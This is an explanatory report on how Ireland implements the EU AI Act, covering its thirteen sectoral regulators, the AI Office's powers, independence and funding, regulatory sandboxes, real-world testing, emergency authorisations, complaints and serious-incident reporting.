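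This argument works well for the first eight regulators but much less well for the other five. The Workplace Relations Commission knows a lot about unfair dismissal, but it has never been a product regulator with power to buy samples under a false identity or demand source code. The department recognised this in the Scheme and gave every authority the full set of market surveillance powers to avoid "gaps or misalignment across the sectors". The powers and most of the technical work are new to these five bodies, so the main reason for choosing them is their knowledge of the sector. That is still a good reason in employment, because the worst harm from a hiring tool is likely to be discrimination, and the Commission hears discrimination cases.

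### The case against

The most serious weakness is that some AI systems, most clearly those used in education, seem to have no regulator. Annex III covers software that decides who gets into a university, grades exams or monitors students for cheating, yet education doesn't appear anywhere in the Scheme's tables. The ban on reading people's emotions applies in both workplaces and schools, but the Scheme assigns only the workplace ban to the Workplace Relations Commission and names no regulator for schools.

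The Scheme left other gaps. Coimisiún na Meán covers the transparency duties on platforms and in broadcasting, but the Scheme named no regulator for a chatbot on a shop's own website. It also named none for AI that decides on welfare payments unrelated to health, or for a landlord who scores tenants' creditworthiness but isn't a financial firm.

The minister can close these gaps in the Scheme by regulation, without returning to parliament, and S.I. 405 was an opportunity to do so. The Irish Act doesn't include an education body among its authorities, so unless the minister adds one, schools and universities will have to go to a regulator that mainly works in another field. The AI Office would be the natural choice to cover such areas if the government designates it. A single agency wouldn't have had this problem, because its remit would have included everything that no other body covered.

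A second weakness is that the regulators' expertise in AI, as opposed to their sectors, will be uneven. Thirteen regulators in a small country now need the permanent AI specialists that Article 70 requires, and they compete with technology companies for the same people. *Submission to Nat AI Act Consultation* (2024), from University College Dublin's Centre for Digital Policy, lists the burden on resources first in its discussion of distributed governance. The Irish Times (2026) headlined its editorial of 10 August "Ireland is spreading the burden widely". The burden is also uneven, because the Data Protection Commission supervises many of the world's largest technology companies, whereas the railway regulator might never see an AI case. The AI Office is meant to reduce the problem by lending experts to the other regulators.

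Some of the chosen bodies also have a conflict of interest. The Health Service Executive runs most of Ireland's public health services, so it will regulate AI in emergency triage while also being one of its most likely users. If a triage system in one of its own hospitals puts patients in danger, the executive would have to investigate itself. The EU AI Act requires authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, which the executive probably can't do without strictly separating the two roles internally. The government could avoid the problem by giving emergency triage to the Health Products Regulatory Authority, which doesn't run hospitals.

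The thirteen regulators could also interpret the same phrases, such as "human oversight", inconsistently. A firm that sells similar ranking software to employers and to banks could get two different answers. IHREC's concern about coherence applies here. To address this, the department put the authorities in a forum under the AI Office, which can encourage a common approach but can't impose one.

Dealing with several regulators will probably take businesses time. RPC's *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) tells companies to expect several Irish regulators rather than one AI agency, and advises them to work out now which authority would cover each of their high-risk systems. A large bank would have at least three: the Central Bank for lending, the Workplace Relations Commission for recruitment and the Data Protection Commission for its customers' data. The bank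 has lawyers to do this work, but the small software firm that built its scoring tool may not, and the firm's position is harder to work out.

The Irish Act lets people complain to the AI Office, which can pass the complaint to the right authority if there is one, so they don't need to know which regulator to approach. In the Scheme, the department expected the Office to receive some "stray" complaints.

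On balance, the distributed model seems right for AI in products, finance and policing, where a separate agency would have duplicated regulators that Ireland needs anyway. The case for the five additional bodies is weaker. A good compromise would have kept the Workplace Relations Commission and Coimisiún na Meán, which have relevant expertise, and given a central body everything that didn't clearly belong to an existing regulator. The Scheme's plan to designate the AI Office came close to this, but the department gave the Office no sector to supervise.

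### Other countries

Spain, the usual contrast with Ireland, created a dedicated AI agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU AI Act became law. Euronews (2025) listed both countries among only seven that had a single point of contact by September 2025, so the two models were about equally quick to produce one.

Spain's structure is also closer to Ireland's than it looks. Under the draft law that the Spanish government approved in March 2025, AESIA would share supervision with several older bodies. The Bank of Spain would supervise credit scoring, the data protection agency would supervise biometric systems and border control, and separate authorities would cover the courts and elections. Product regulators would continue to oversee their own products. AESIA would be the default regulator for everything else, including employment and education, whereas Ireland's Scheme had no default regulator.

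Germany's draft law took a middle course, in which the financial supervisor and the product regulators kept their own fields and most of the remaining work went to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks. This avoids the cost of a new agency and still gives companies an obvious first place to ask. However, Ireland has no regulator with the Bundesnetzagentur's size and breadth. ComReg would have been the nearest equivalent, but it doesn't regulate energy.

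Changing the number of regulators doesn't guarantee a faster start. Austria still hadn't appointed its market surveillance authorities in June 2026. There is little enforcement to compare so far because the high-risk rules that will produce most of the work don't apply until December 2027. A complaint about a hiring tool will then go to the Workplace Relations Commission in Ireland and, if the Spanish draft law passes in its current form, to AESIA in Spain.

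## What does the AI Office of Ireland do, and how independent is it?

The AI Office of Ireland coordinates the thirteen AI regulators, acts as Ireland's contact point for the EU AI Act, and promotes AI innovation and literacy. It doesn't fine companies, and it can't tell another regulator how to handle a case. The Irish Act makes the Office independent, but the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment appoints its board, sets its budget jointly with the public expenditure minister, and can order it to follow government policy in some of its work. The Scheme would have given the minister more control.

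### Functions

Section 42 of the Irish Act made the Office the single point of contact. The enterprise minister had held that role in the interim, and a unit of officials in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment did the work. In its notes to the Scheme, the department said it expected the Office to represent Ireland on the EU's AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the law. It also expected the Office to collect the information that Ireland must send to the Commission, such as regulators' annual reports and details of the fines they impose.

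Within Ireland, the Office must encourage the regulators to apply the law consistently, help them share information and support their joint investigations. It does this partly through a Cooperation Forum. Head 34 of the Scheme would have required every competent authority to send a representative, the Office to chair the forum, and members to meet at least once a quarter. Section 45 of the Irish Act replaces these rules with one sentence requiring the Office to establish a forum. The Office can still run the forum as the department planned, but a regulator that stopped attending would not break any express rule.

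The forum also cannot bind its members. The department wrote in the note to Head 9 that the Office "will not direct enforcement at a sectoral level", and the Irish Act gives the Office no power to do so. If the Workplace Relations Commission and the Central Bank disagreed about how closely a person must check the output of ranking software, the Office could put the question on the forum's agenda, ask an expert for a paper and circulate a common interpretation. If the Workplace Relations Commission still disagreed, it could apply its own view.

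This makes consistency harder, but Ireland probably had little choice. EU law requires the Data Protection Commission and the Central Bank to be independent of government in much of their work, so a body that answers to a minister could hardly give them orders about their cases.

The Office's expert pool may matter more to the smaller regulators than the forum does. If the Commission for Railway Regulation had to examine AI in the controls of a cable car, it could ask the Office for a specialist instead of hiring one for one case. The specialist would advise, but the Commission would still make the decision. The department described a "centralised pool of technical expertise" in the Scheme, but section 9 only requires the Office to "facilitate access" to technical, legal and regulatory expertise. The Office could meet this duty with a list of outside consultants.

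Section 43 also requires the Office to keep a national AI register. The register must cover:

- every prohibited practice in Ireland
- every serious incident that a provider reports about a high-risk system
- high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic, which providers register nationally and not in the EU's own database
- any other incident or notification that the EU AI Act requires someone to report.

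The Scheme's list had no separate entry for serious incidents. The Irish Act leaves open whether the Office should record a prohibited practice as soon as a regulator suspects one or only after an adjudicator has found a breach. The timing would matter a great deal to a company in a disputed case.

The Office also nominates the adjudicators who decide on fines, can set up a regulatory sandbox, and passes complaints to the right regulator.

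### The missing market surveillance role

The Scheme would have made the Office Ireland's single point of contact, which EU law requires to be a market surveillance authority. The Office would have held that status in name only, with no sector to supervise. King and colleagues took this to mean that it would not act as a market surveillance authority, at least at first.

The Irish Act makes the Office the contact point but doesn't make it a market surveillance authority, so the Act on its own doesn't meet the EU requirement that the contact point be one. The minister can correct this without going back to parliament, because section 2 defines market surveillance authorities by reference to ministerial regulations. Matheson reported that the government intended to do this.

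The Commission will probably deal with the Office whether or not it is designated as a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority, but it counts as a competent authority only if it is one of the two. Article 70 requires competent authorities to act independently and governments to give them adequate money and staff. Without a designation, the Office can't clearly rely on either guarantee.

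Designation as a market surveillance authority would not by itself give the Office any AI products to inspect. Such authorities can appoint authorised officers, but those officers' main powers cover only the AI products assigned to their authority, and an Office with no sector would have none. If the government later gave it a sector such as education, the Office would both investigate companies and nominate the adjudicators, a conflict that would need to be resolved.

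### The board and the chief executive

A board of seven governs the Office, and a chief executive runs it. Peter Burke, then enterprise minister, filled these posts within about a week. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) announced Paul Byrne's appointment as first chief executive on 30 July 2026. Byrne is also president of an international alliance of professional and occupational regulators, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First head of Ireland's AI Office appointed*.

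The board followed on 5 August, in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026). Its chair is Mary Doyle, a retired senior civil servant. The Law Society of Ireland's *Mary Doyle first chair of Ireland's AI Office* (2026) lists posts in the departments of the Taoiseach (the prime minister), health and education. Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland as first chair* names the other six members:

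- Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin
- Michelle Kearney, of the enterprise department
- Siobhan Noble, chief data and AI officer at Carne, a fund management company
- Donal Rooney, a chartered accountant
- Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at the image library Shutterstock
- Alan Smeaton, emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University.

The board is strong on computing and includes a lawyer, but none of the members' job titles suggests experience in workers' rights or consumer protection, two of the fields Conway-Walsh had asked for in the Dáil. Kearney's seat also puts an enterprise department official on the board of a body that is supposed to be independent of that department. This doesn't help the Office look independent, although one official among seven can't control a vote and may help a new body deal with its parent department.

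Two board members work for companies that use or sell AI. Section 23 requires members to disclose any material interest in a matter, leave the meeting and take no part in the decision. Conflicts of interest are a smaller risk here than at a regulator, because the board doesn't decide cases against companies.

Section 14 limits the first board's terms to three years for three of the members and four years for the other three and the chair. Later members can serve up to five years at a time, and nobody can serve more than eight years in total. Irish Legal News gave the members' terms as five years, which is the maximum only for later members.

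The Scheme would have let the minister appoint and remove the chief executive. In the note to Head 11, the department argued that this "ensures strong accountability and alignment with national policy objectives". Section 24 of the Irish Act instead gives the appointment to the board, with the minister's consent. Section 28 lets the board dismiss the chief executive after considering the minister's views, and the minister must then put the board's reasons before parliament. The Act also removes the seat that the Scheme gave the chief executive on the board, which supervises the chief executive.

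None of this affected Byrne's appointment. The Irish Act let the minister choose the first chief executive before the Office existed, for a term of up to five years, so the board might not choose one itself until 2031.

The board is the weak point in this arrangement. When a seat is vacant, the minister must choose from people recommended by the Public Appointments Service, the state's recruitment body. But the Irish Act exempted the first members if the minister had designated them before section 12 took effect. The minister can also remove a member under a broad test, whenever removal is "necessary for the effective and efficient performance" of the board's oversight. The member has 30 working days to respond, and the minister must consider the rest of the board's views. The minister does not have to give parliament the reasons, although parliament must be given them when the board dismisses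 a chief executive. A minister could therefore put pressure on the chief executive by replacing board members, though this would be slow and hard to hide.

### When the minister can give orders

Head 8 of the Scheme provided that the Office would operate independently. Head 10A, however, let the minister order the Office in writing to comply with any government policy the minister specified. This power covered all the Office's functions, including its coordination of the regulators. The department based the power on a 2014 provision for the consumer regulator and described it in the note as a balance between operational independence and consistent government policy.

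After the committee's last hearing, IHREC listed independence first among its concerns about the Scheme. The Bill that followed in June addressed part of the criticism by changing how the Office gets its chief executive and narrowing the power to give directions. Without a committee report, it is hard to know whether the witnesses or the government's own lawyers persuaded it to make these changes.

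Under section 11 of the Irish Act, a direction can require compliance only with government policies on AI, and some of the Office's work is exempt.

| The Office's work | Can the minister give a direction? |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the regulators | No |
| Supporting information sharing and joint investigations | No |
| Arranging access to experts | No |
| Nominating adjudicators and assigning them to cases | No |
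| Promoting innovation and literacy | Yes |
| Making the public aware of AI and of their rights | Yes |
| Advising the minister | Yes |
| Acting as single point of contact | Yes, because section 11 doesn't exempt it |
| Keeping the AI register and passing on complaints | Yes, because section 11 doesn't exempt them |
| New functions that the minister adds by order | Yes |

The exemptions cover the work where political interference would do the most harm. A minister can't order the Office to discourage a joint investigation of a large employer or nominate a particular adjudicator. The government may have left the contact-point role out of the exemptions on purpose, because it will want a say in the position Ireland's representative takes in Brussels.

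The case for letting the minister direct the Office's work on the register and complaints seems weaker, though the danger is probably small. A direction must be based on a policy of the government as a whole, and it can't override the Office's duties under the Act, such as the duty to record serious incidents. The minister must also lay a copy before both houses of parliament, so a direction to hold back complaints about a favoured company would become public. But section 11 sets no deadline for laying the copy, and the Office must comply even if parliament hasn't seen it yet.

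Section 9 gives the government a weaker form of influence over everything the Office does. It requires the Office to "have regard to" the policies and objectives of the government and of any minister when these relate to its functions, so the Office must consider them but doesn't have to follow them. This duty extends to coordination, where the minister can't give orders. For example, if the government had a policy of cutting paperwork for small firms, the Office would have to consider it when suggesting a common approach to the regulators.

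The failed amendments that Murphy supported would have separated the Office further from the department. The powers over the Office also belong to the post, not to the person who made the first appointments. Burke had become culture minister by November, when Irish Legal News' *Sinéad McSweeney appointed Ireland's Online Safety Commissioner* reported an appointment to Coimisiún na Meán, one of the regulators the Office coordinates.

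### Promoting AI while coordinating its regulators

The Scheme gave the Office the job of promoting "AI innovation and adoption" as well as literacy. The Irish Act drops "adoption" and adds a duty to make people more aware of their rights and obligations under the EU AI Act. This change is useful because an office charged with increasing adoption would have had a reason to welcome every AI system bought by a hospital or employer, whether or not the relevant regulator was satisfied with it.

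There are good arguments for keeping promotion and coordination together. A small company that asks the Office for help with a new product can learn about its legal duties before spending much money, and regulators can learn from the same conversations what companies are building. The EU AI Act aims to support innovation and to protect people, and Byrne said when appointed that the aim was for innovation to "flourish whilst protecting fundamental rights and public confidence in AI".

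The two jobs can still conflict. Suppose the Workplace Relations Commission starts investigating a widely used hiring tool while the Office is encouraging small businesses to try AI in recruitment. The Office can't stop the investigation, but it could be slow to find the Commission an expert, or could play down the case in the forum. The Act doesn't require the Office to keep the staff who promote AI separate from those who support the regulators.

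Section 11 makes this tension a little worse, because the minister can give orders about promotion but not about coordination. If the government wants quick results from AI, it can insist on them in the Office's promotional work. The board could reduce the problem by setting up separate teams for promotion and coordination, and by publishing what each regulator asked for and how long it waited.

### Money and staff

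The Office depends on an annual grant from the state. Under section 37, the enterprise minister "may" advance it money each year, and the public expenditure minister must consent to the amount. The Irish Act guarantees no minimum budget or headcount. Both ministers must also approve the number of staff, their grades and their pay. The enterprise minister must agree before the Office borrows an employee from another public body.

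This arrangement is ordinary for a small Irish state body, but it gives the government more practical influence than section 11 does. The government could hold the Office's grant flat in 2027 without the written order that a direction requires, explaining which policy it serves, and that decision could determine whether the Office had two AI specialists to lend or ten. The Office has more freedom to hire consultants because it doesn't need a minister's approval, but it must consider official guidelines on fees and pay the fees from the same grant.

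Head 111 of the Scheme also let regulators that already charged a levy extend it to fund their AI work. King and colleagues pointed out that this did not create a new power for regulators without a levy. The Office had no levy, so Head 111 would not have helped it either.

The Irish Act contains no equivalent of Head 111. Companies therefore don't face a new general AI levy, and regulators that hoped to recover their costs will have to use existing powers or ask the state for more. The Central Bank is in the best position because it already charges the firms it regulates. The Irish Act adds the EU AI Act to the laws it enforces, so it may be able to include the cost in those charges.

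A levy would have made some regulators less dependent on each year's budget and put the cost on the industries that create the work. But two companies selling similar software could have paid different amounts only because one company's regulator already had a levy. Dropping the levy avoided that problem but left the state to provide most of the money, when thirteen regulators and the Office all need AI specialists.

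### What parliament and the public can see

The chief executive must appear before parliamentary committees when they ask. The Dáil's Public Accounts Committee can ask about the Office's spending and efficiency, and other committees about its general administration. At these hearings, the chief executive may not question or comment on the merits of government policy. A committee could learn that the Office had too few experts to meet the regulators' requests, but not whether the chief executive thought the government's AI policy was a mistake. The Office is required to advise the minister only when the minister asks.

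Members of the public have much less access. The Scheme would have added the Office to a schedule of the Freedom of Information Act 2014 listing bodies that the law covers only in part or not at all, but it did not specify which applied. Under section 139 of the Irish Act, the 2014 Act covers only records on the general administration of the Office's functions. A journalist could probably obtain records on recruitment or spending, but not the minutes of a forum discussion about a risky product.

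In the note to Head 31, the department justified the secrecy by saying that companies need to know their trade secrets are safe. That is a fair concern, and the law treats the Data Protection Commission similarly, but unlike the Office, the Commission investigates individual companies. Freedom of information law also exempts commercially sensitive records, and that exemption could have protected trade secrets without excluding nearly all of the Office's main work.

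Public access to the AI register has narrowed as well. Head 37 of the Scheme would have opened it to other authorities and, "where appropriate, the public". Section 43 of the Irish Act requires a "secure and accessible format" but gives nobody a right to inspect the register. The Office could publish it, or at least a version without confidential details. That would let people see how often banned uses of AI occur in Ireland and would address some of IHREC's concern about transparency.

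The Irish Act sets few firm deadlines for the Office. The Office must set up the register and write its first three-year strategy "as soon as practicable", and the Act sets no deadline for the forum. The board must meet at least once every three months. If the Office's accounts follow the calendar year, those for 2026 must go to the state auditor by 1 April 2027. Because the Office existed for only five months of 2026, section 40 requires its first annual report to cover both 2026 and 2027, and that report is due by the end of June 2028. By then, the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring will have applied for almost seven months.

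## When may developers test AI under supervision or skip the usual checks?

A developer can try out an AI system in a regulatory sandbox, or get a regulator's permission to test a high-risk system on real people. In an emergency, a regulator can allow the use of a high-risk system before its provider has finished the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The bans in Article 5 of the Act still apply in all three cases.

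Software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency could use all three. If a start-up in Galway wrote such a tool and it wasn't a medical device, the Health Service Executive would regulate it.

### Inside a sandbox

The start-up would first agree a sandbox plan with the authority that runs the sandbox. The plan covers what the start-up wants to develop or test, the safeguards, and the help it will get. The authority advises the start-up during the project and can halt it if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. EU law sets no maximum length for a project, so the time allowed depends on its size and complexity. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did and learned.

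The European Commission adopted common rules for sandboxes, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. According to the recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website about EU law, a company that leaves a sandbox with an exit report gets no presumption that its system complies. Regulators and notified bodies should still count the report in the company's favour and use it to speed up their own checks.

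The more valuable benefit is protection from fines. If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, Article 57 bars authorities from fining it for breaches of the EU AI Act in the sandbox. It remains liable for any harm the experiment causes to other people. Sandboxes in other fields can go further and include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). On 4 December 2026, during Ireland's Council presidency, the member states agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds.

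### Who would run the Irish sandbox

Under section 46 of the Irish Act, the AI Office of Ireland "may" establish one or more sandboxes, but it is not required to. EU law does require Ireland to take part in at least one. If the Office did not establish a sandbox, another Irish authority would have to, or Ireland would have to share one with another member state.

Article 57 also requires a country's competent authorities to establish the sandbox, so a minister would first have to designate the Office as a competent authority, which the Irish Act did not do. Even then, the Office would need other regulators' help, and it would have to involve the Health Service Executive for the triage tool.

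Unusually, the Scheme gave the Office more freedom over the sandbox than the Irish Act does. Lynch and Davis point out that Head 35 let the Office issue its own guidelines and procedures and did not mention ministerial regulations. Section 46 of the Act lets the minister make regulations on how the sandbox works, including the criteria for choosing applicants.

The regulations will probably have to cover appeals too. The Commission's recitals refer to a right to appeal against a rejected application, with a hearing, access to the file and reasons for the decision, but Section 46 contains no appeal procedure.

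### Reusing patient records

To train its tool, the start-up would want records of past visits to emergency departments. Hospitals collected those records to treat patients, and data protection law restricts their use for other purposes. Section 47 allows the reuse of lawfully collected personal data in a sandbox, but only under the conditions in Article 59 of the EU AI Act. The main ones are:

- The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as public health, transport safety or the quality of public services.
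- The developer must need the data to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data must not be good enough.
- The developer must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it when the project ends or the retention period runs out.
- The work must not lead to decisions that affect the people in the records.

The triage tool would fit the public health category. The second condition is harder to meet because the start-up would have to explain why artificial patient records wouldn't work. A company developing software to rank job applicants would probably fail the first condition, since private recruitment isn't a listed area.

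When a project uses personal data, section 47 requires the Office to involve the Data Protection Commission in running the sandbox and supervising its data protection aspects. This can benefit the company, because the protection from fines extends to data protection law if the Commission takes an active part in supervising the project and gives guidance on compliance.

### Priority for small firms

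Head 35 would have given small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, priority access to the sandbox. Section 46 leaves this out, as Lynch and Davis noted before the Dáil debate. The omission makes little legal difference because Article 62 of the EU AI Act, which applies directly in Ireland, requires member states to give these firms priority. The Digital Omnibus left Article 62 unchanged.

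To get priority, a firm needs a registered office or branch in the EU, and it must still meet the eligibility and selection criteria. Europalov's text of the recitals lists factors authorities should consider when choosing participants, including how new the system is, what legal difficulty it raises, how much regulators and other companies could learn from it, and whether it would benefit the public. An authority can also consider its own capacity, so it could still turn away a small firm with a good project if the sandbox is full.

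Small firms and public bodies should take part free of charge unless the project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must explain in advance. A large company may have to pay, but no more than the service costs to provide.

### The deadline, and whether Ireland has a sandbox

The final text of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires each country to have at least one national sandbox operating by **2 August 2027**. The Commission's implementing regulation uses the same deadline, but other published sources give different dates. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in April, says the sandbox provisions take effect on 2 August 2026, which was correct at the time. Lynch and Davis give that date in their text but 2 December 2027 in a table.

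Ireland probably didn't have a working sandbox in early December 2026. The Office was only about four months old, and the Commission had published the common rules on 11 November.

If Ireland waits until the deadline to open the sandbox, it will be too late for many of the firms that need it most. Authorities can take up to three months to decide on an application, so the first participants might start in November 2027, about a month before the high-risk rules for uses such as triage apply. The Commission encourages pilot projects even before a country has formally designated its authorities. A pilot in the first half of 2027 would help the Galway start-up much more.

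The Parliament's researchers also warned that some national sandboxes would have more resources than others, and that developers might choose the less strict ones. The Commission's answer is a single set of criteria and templates for the whole EU, which should make the paperwork similar everywhere but won't give the sandboxes equal resources.

Some companies in Ireland may end up in a different sandbox. The Digital Omnibus lets the EU AI Office set one up for the systems it supervises itself, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model.

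### Testing on real patients

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes laboratory research on a system that isn't yet on the market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the start-up would need permission to try its tool in a working emergency department.

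A test inside a sandbox becomes part of the sandbox plan, but for a test outside one, the start-up applies to the regulator for its field under section 48 of the Irish Act. No Head in the Scheme is named after this kind of testing. Head 44 is titled "Request to organise testing of a high-risk AI system", but that title matches section 59, on tests requested by fundamental rights bodies.

The application must include a testing plan and meet every condition in Article 60. The test can last up to six months. The start-up can extend it once, by up to six more months, if it first notifies the regulator and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. Patients can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted.

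Consent would be the hardest condition for a triage tool. Patients must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. Someone who arrives unconscious can't consent, so the start-up would probably have to leave out many of the most urgent cases, where mistakes matter most. A sensible plan would have nurses rank patients as usual while the software produced its own ranking in the background. The start-up could then compare the two rankings for patients who had consented, without putting anyone at risk.

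If a regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, EU law treats the test as approved, but only if national law provides for tacit approval. The Irish Act doesn't mention tacit approval and sets no deadline for a decision. An Irish applicant would therefore be unwise to start testing without written permission, even after 30 days.

#### Stopping a test

If a serious incident occurs or the start-up stops meeting the conditions, the regulator can suspend the test, end it or require changes. Under section 49, the regulator must first send the start-up a notice with its reasons. The start-up then has 14 working days to respond, unless the notice sets a shorter period.

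In urgent cases, a suspension can take effect later if the start-up doesn't reply to the regulator's notice than if it does. If the regulator allows two days for a response and the start-up replies, the regulator can decide as soon as it has considered the reply. Without a reply, the suspension takes effect only 14 working days after the notice, which is almost three weeks. Patients have some protection in the meantime because Article 60 requires the start-up to reduce the danger immediately after a serious incident, or else to suspend or end the test.

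#### Independent review

Section 50 gives the start-up 14 working days to request a review if the regulator refuses permission or decides to stop or change a test. The regulator must appoint an independent reviewer, who recommends either upholding the decision or reconsidering it. The reviewer can't overturn the decision, and the regulator can reach the same conclusion again as long as it gives reasons. The section doesn't pause a suspension during the review.

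The right to a review also has two gaps. A company that doesn't respond to a proposed suspension seems to lose the right, because section 50 covers only decisions that the regulator makes after considering a response. The second gap concerns applicants who meet all the conditions. Under section 48, the regulator "may" permit their tests. If it still refused, section 50 wouldn't clearly apply, because it refers to refusals for failing to meet the conditions. The company might have to go to court instead.

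#### Toys, medical devices and cars

Article 60 originally covered only the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as triage and recruitment. The Digital Omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, including toys and medical devices. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* dates the change to 2 August 2026. Section 48 refers to Article 60 without listing the systems it covers, so Ireland didn't need to amend the section.

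A separate rule, the new Article 60a, lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B, but only after they adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission. The Irish Act contains no such framework, though the government's promised second Act would be an obvious place for one.

### Emergency use before the checks are complete

Now assume that it is January 2029 and that a severe flu outbreak has filled the hospital. The triage tool works well in tests, but the start-up hasn't finished its conformity assessment. Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows a regulator to authorise the tool temporarily, for exceptional reasons of:

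- public security
- the protection of people's lives and health
- environmental protection
- the protection of key industrial and infrastructure assets.

Head 43 of the Scheme covered these authorisations, and sections 55 and 56 of the Irish Act now do. The regulator requires a justified request. The authorisation applies only in Ireland and for a limited period, during which the start-up must complete its assessment without undue delay.

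The regulator must also conclude that the tool meets the EU AI Act's substantive requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight, which limits how much time the procedure can save. Providers of triage tools normally assess their own systems, so the start-up would be asking a regulator to reach a conclusion that the start-up would usually reach itself. If its own assessment were nearly complete, finishing it might be quicker. Temporary authorisation seems more useful for a system that is waiting for a notified body to assess it.

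If the Health Service Executive authorises the tool, it must inform the AI Office of Ireland, the Commission and the other member states. None of them has to approve the authorisation first, so the hospital can start using the tool at once. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within 15 calendar days of being informed, the authorisation counts as justified. If one of them objects, the Commission consults Ireland and the companies involved, then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission decides it isn't, the Executive must withdraw it.

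This outside check matters here because the overcrowded hospital would probably be one of the Executive's own.

If the Executive intended to refuse, it would have to tell the start-up, which would have 14 working days to argue its case. Unlike with real-world testing, there would be no independent review.

In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, police and civil protection bodies can start using a high-risk system immediately and request authorisation during or after its use. For example, a civil protection body could use software to rank emergency calls during a flood and apply the next day. If the regulator refused, the body would have to stop immediately and discard everything the system had produced. A hospital is probably not a civil protection body, so it would have to wait for the Executive's decision.

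If the triage tool were a medical device, the start-up would instead have to apply to the Health Products Regulatory Authority under medical device law, because Article 46 leaves emergency exceptions for products in Section A of Annex I to the laws on those products. The hospital and the start-up would lose time in an emergency if they had not already settled whether the tool was a medical device.

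## How do regulators learn of a problem, and what can their inspectors do?

Irish regulators learn of problems with AI systems mainly from complaints, companies' reports of serious incidents, and nine public bodies that protect people's rights. They can also start an investigation on their own initiative. Their inspectors can enter business premises, demand documents, and buy a product under a false identity. They can then order a company to fix a system or take it off the market. Ignoring such an order is a crime, although breaking the EU AI Act itself usually isn't.

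### Complaints

Anyone can complain under section 61 of the Irish Act, whether or not an AI system has harmed them. Head 48 of the Scheme would have let people complain only to a market surveillance authority, but the version the Oireachtas passed also lets them complain to the AI Office of Ireland.

Suppose a job applicant suspects that hiring software marks people down for career gaps, which would affect mothers most. If the applicant writes to the Office, the Office makes an initial assessment and can pass the complaint to the Workplace Relations Commission. If the European Commission supervises the system, the Office can send the complaint to the EU AI Office instead. The Office must tell the applicant in writing when it passes the complaint to either body.

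The Workplace Relations Commission then makes its own assessment. It can dismiss a complaint that is trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith. It can also act on the complaint, pass it on or "take no further action". The Irish Act attaches no conditions to the last option, so a regulator can drop a serious complaint made in good faith.

The applicant has few rights after that. Section 61 sets no deadline and gives no right to a decision, to reasons or to an appeal. A regulator that sends the complaint to another regulator doesn't have to tell the applicant. A regulator must take the complaint into account in its supervision and follow its own complaints procedure, so some regulators may offer more than the minimum. Under data protection law, by contrast, a person who complains to the Data Protection Commission can go to court if they hear nothing about the complaint's progress for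 three months.

Section 61 doesn't provide for compensation either. The applicant would need to bring a separate claim, in this case under employment equality law. The Workplace Relations Commission also hears those claims, so it could receive two complaints from one person about the same software. Only the discrimination claim could lead to a payment. The time limit for that claim is normally six months, so an applicant who waits for the outcome of the AI complaint could miss it.

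Section 62 protects workers who report breaches of the EU AI Act by applying the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, Ireland's whistleblowing law, to their reports. An employer can't lawfully dismiss or demote an engineer for making such a report. Reports from staff may well be more useful than complaints from the public, because an engineer may have seen the system's test results, while a rejected applicant sees only the rejection email.

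### Reports of serious incidents

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened, as Lynch and Davis explained to members of parliament. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
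- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment left the last of these out of its note to Head 42. The omission has no effect now, because section 57 of the Irish Act uses the EU definition.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is widespread. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

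If software that isn't a medical device ranked an emergency patient too low and the patient died, its provider would have at most 10 days to report it to the Health Service Executive. Medical device law already requires reports of deaths and injuries, so the EU AI Act requires a device's manufacturer to report only breaches of fundamental rights, to the Health Products Regulatory Authority.

A regulator that receives a report has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also send a copy to the AI Office of Ireland and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the nine rights bodies.

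Incident reporting depends on the provider recognising that something has gone wrong. A death or a power cut is easy to notice, but discrimination may show up only as a pattern across thousands of decisions that nobody has compared. Regulators will probably hear about such cases more often from complainants and rights bodies than from providers. Regulators are unlikely to receive many incident reports before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

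### The nine fundamental rights bodies

Section 53 lists the same nine bodies as the Scheme:

- the Electoral Commission (An Coimisiún Toghcháin)
- Coimisiún na Meán
- the Data Protection Commission
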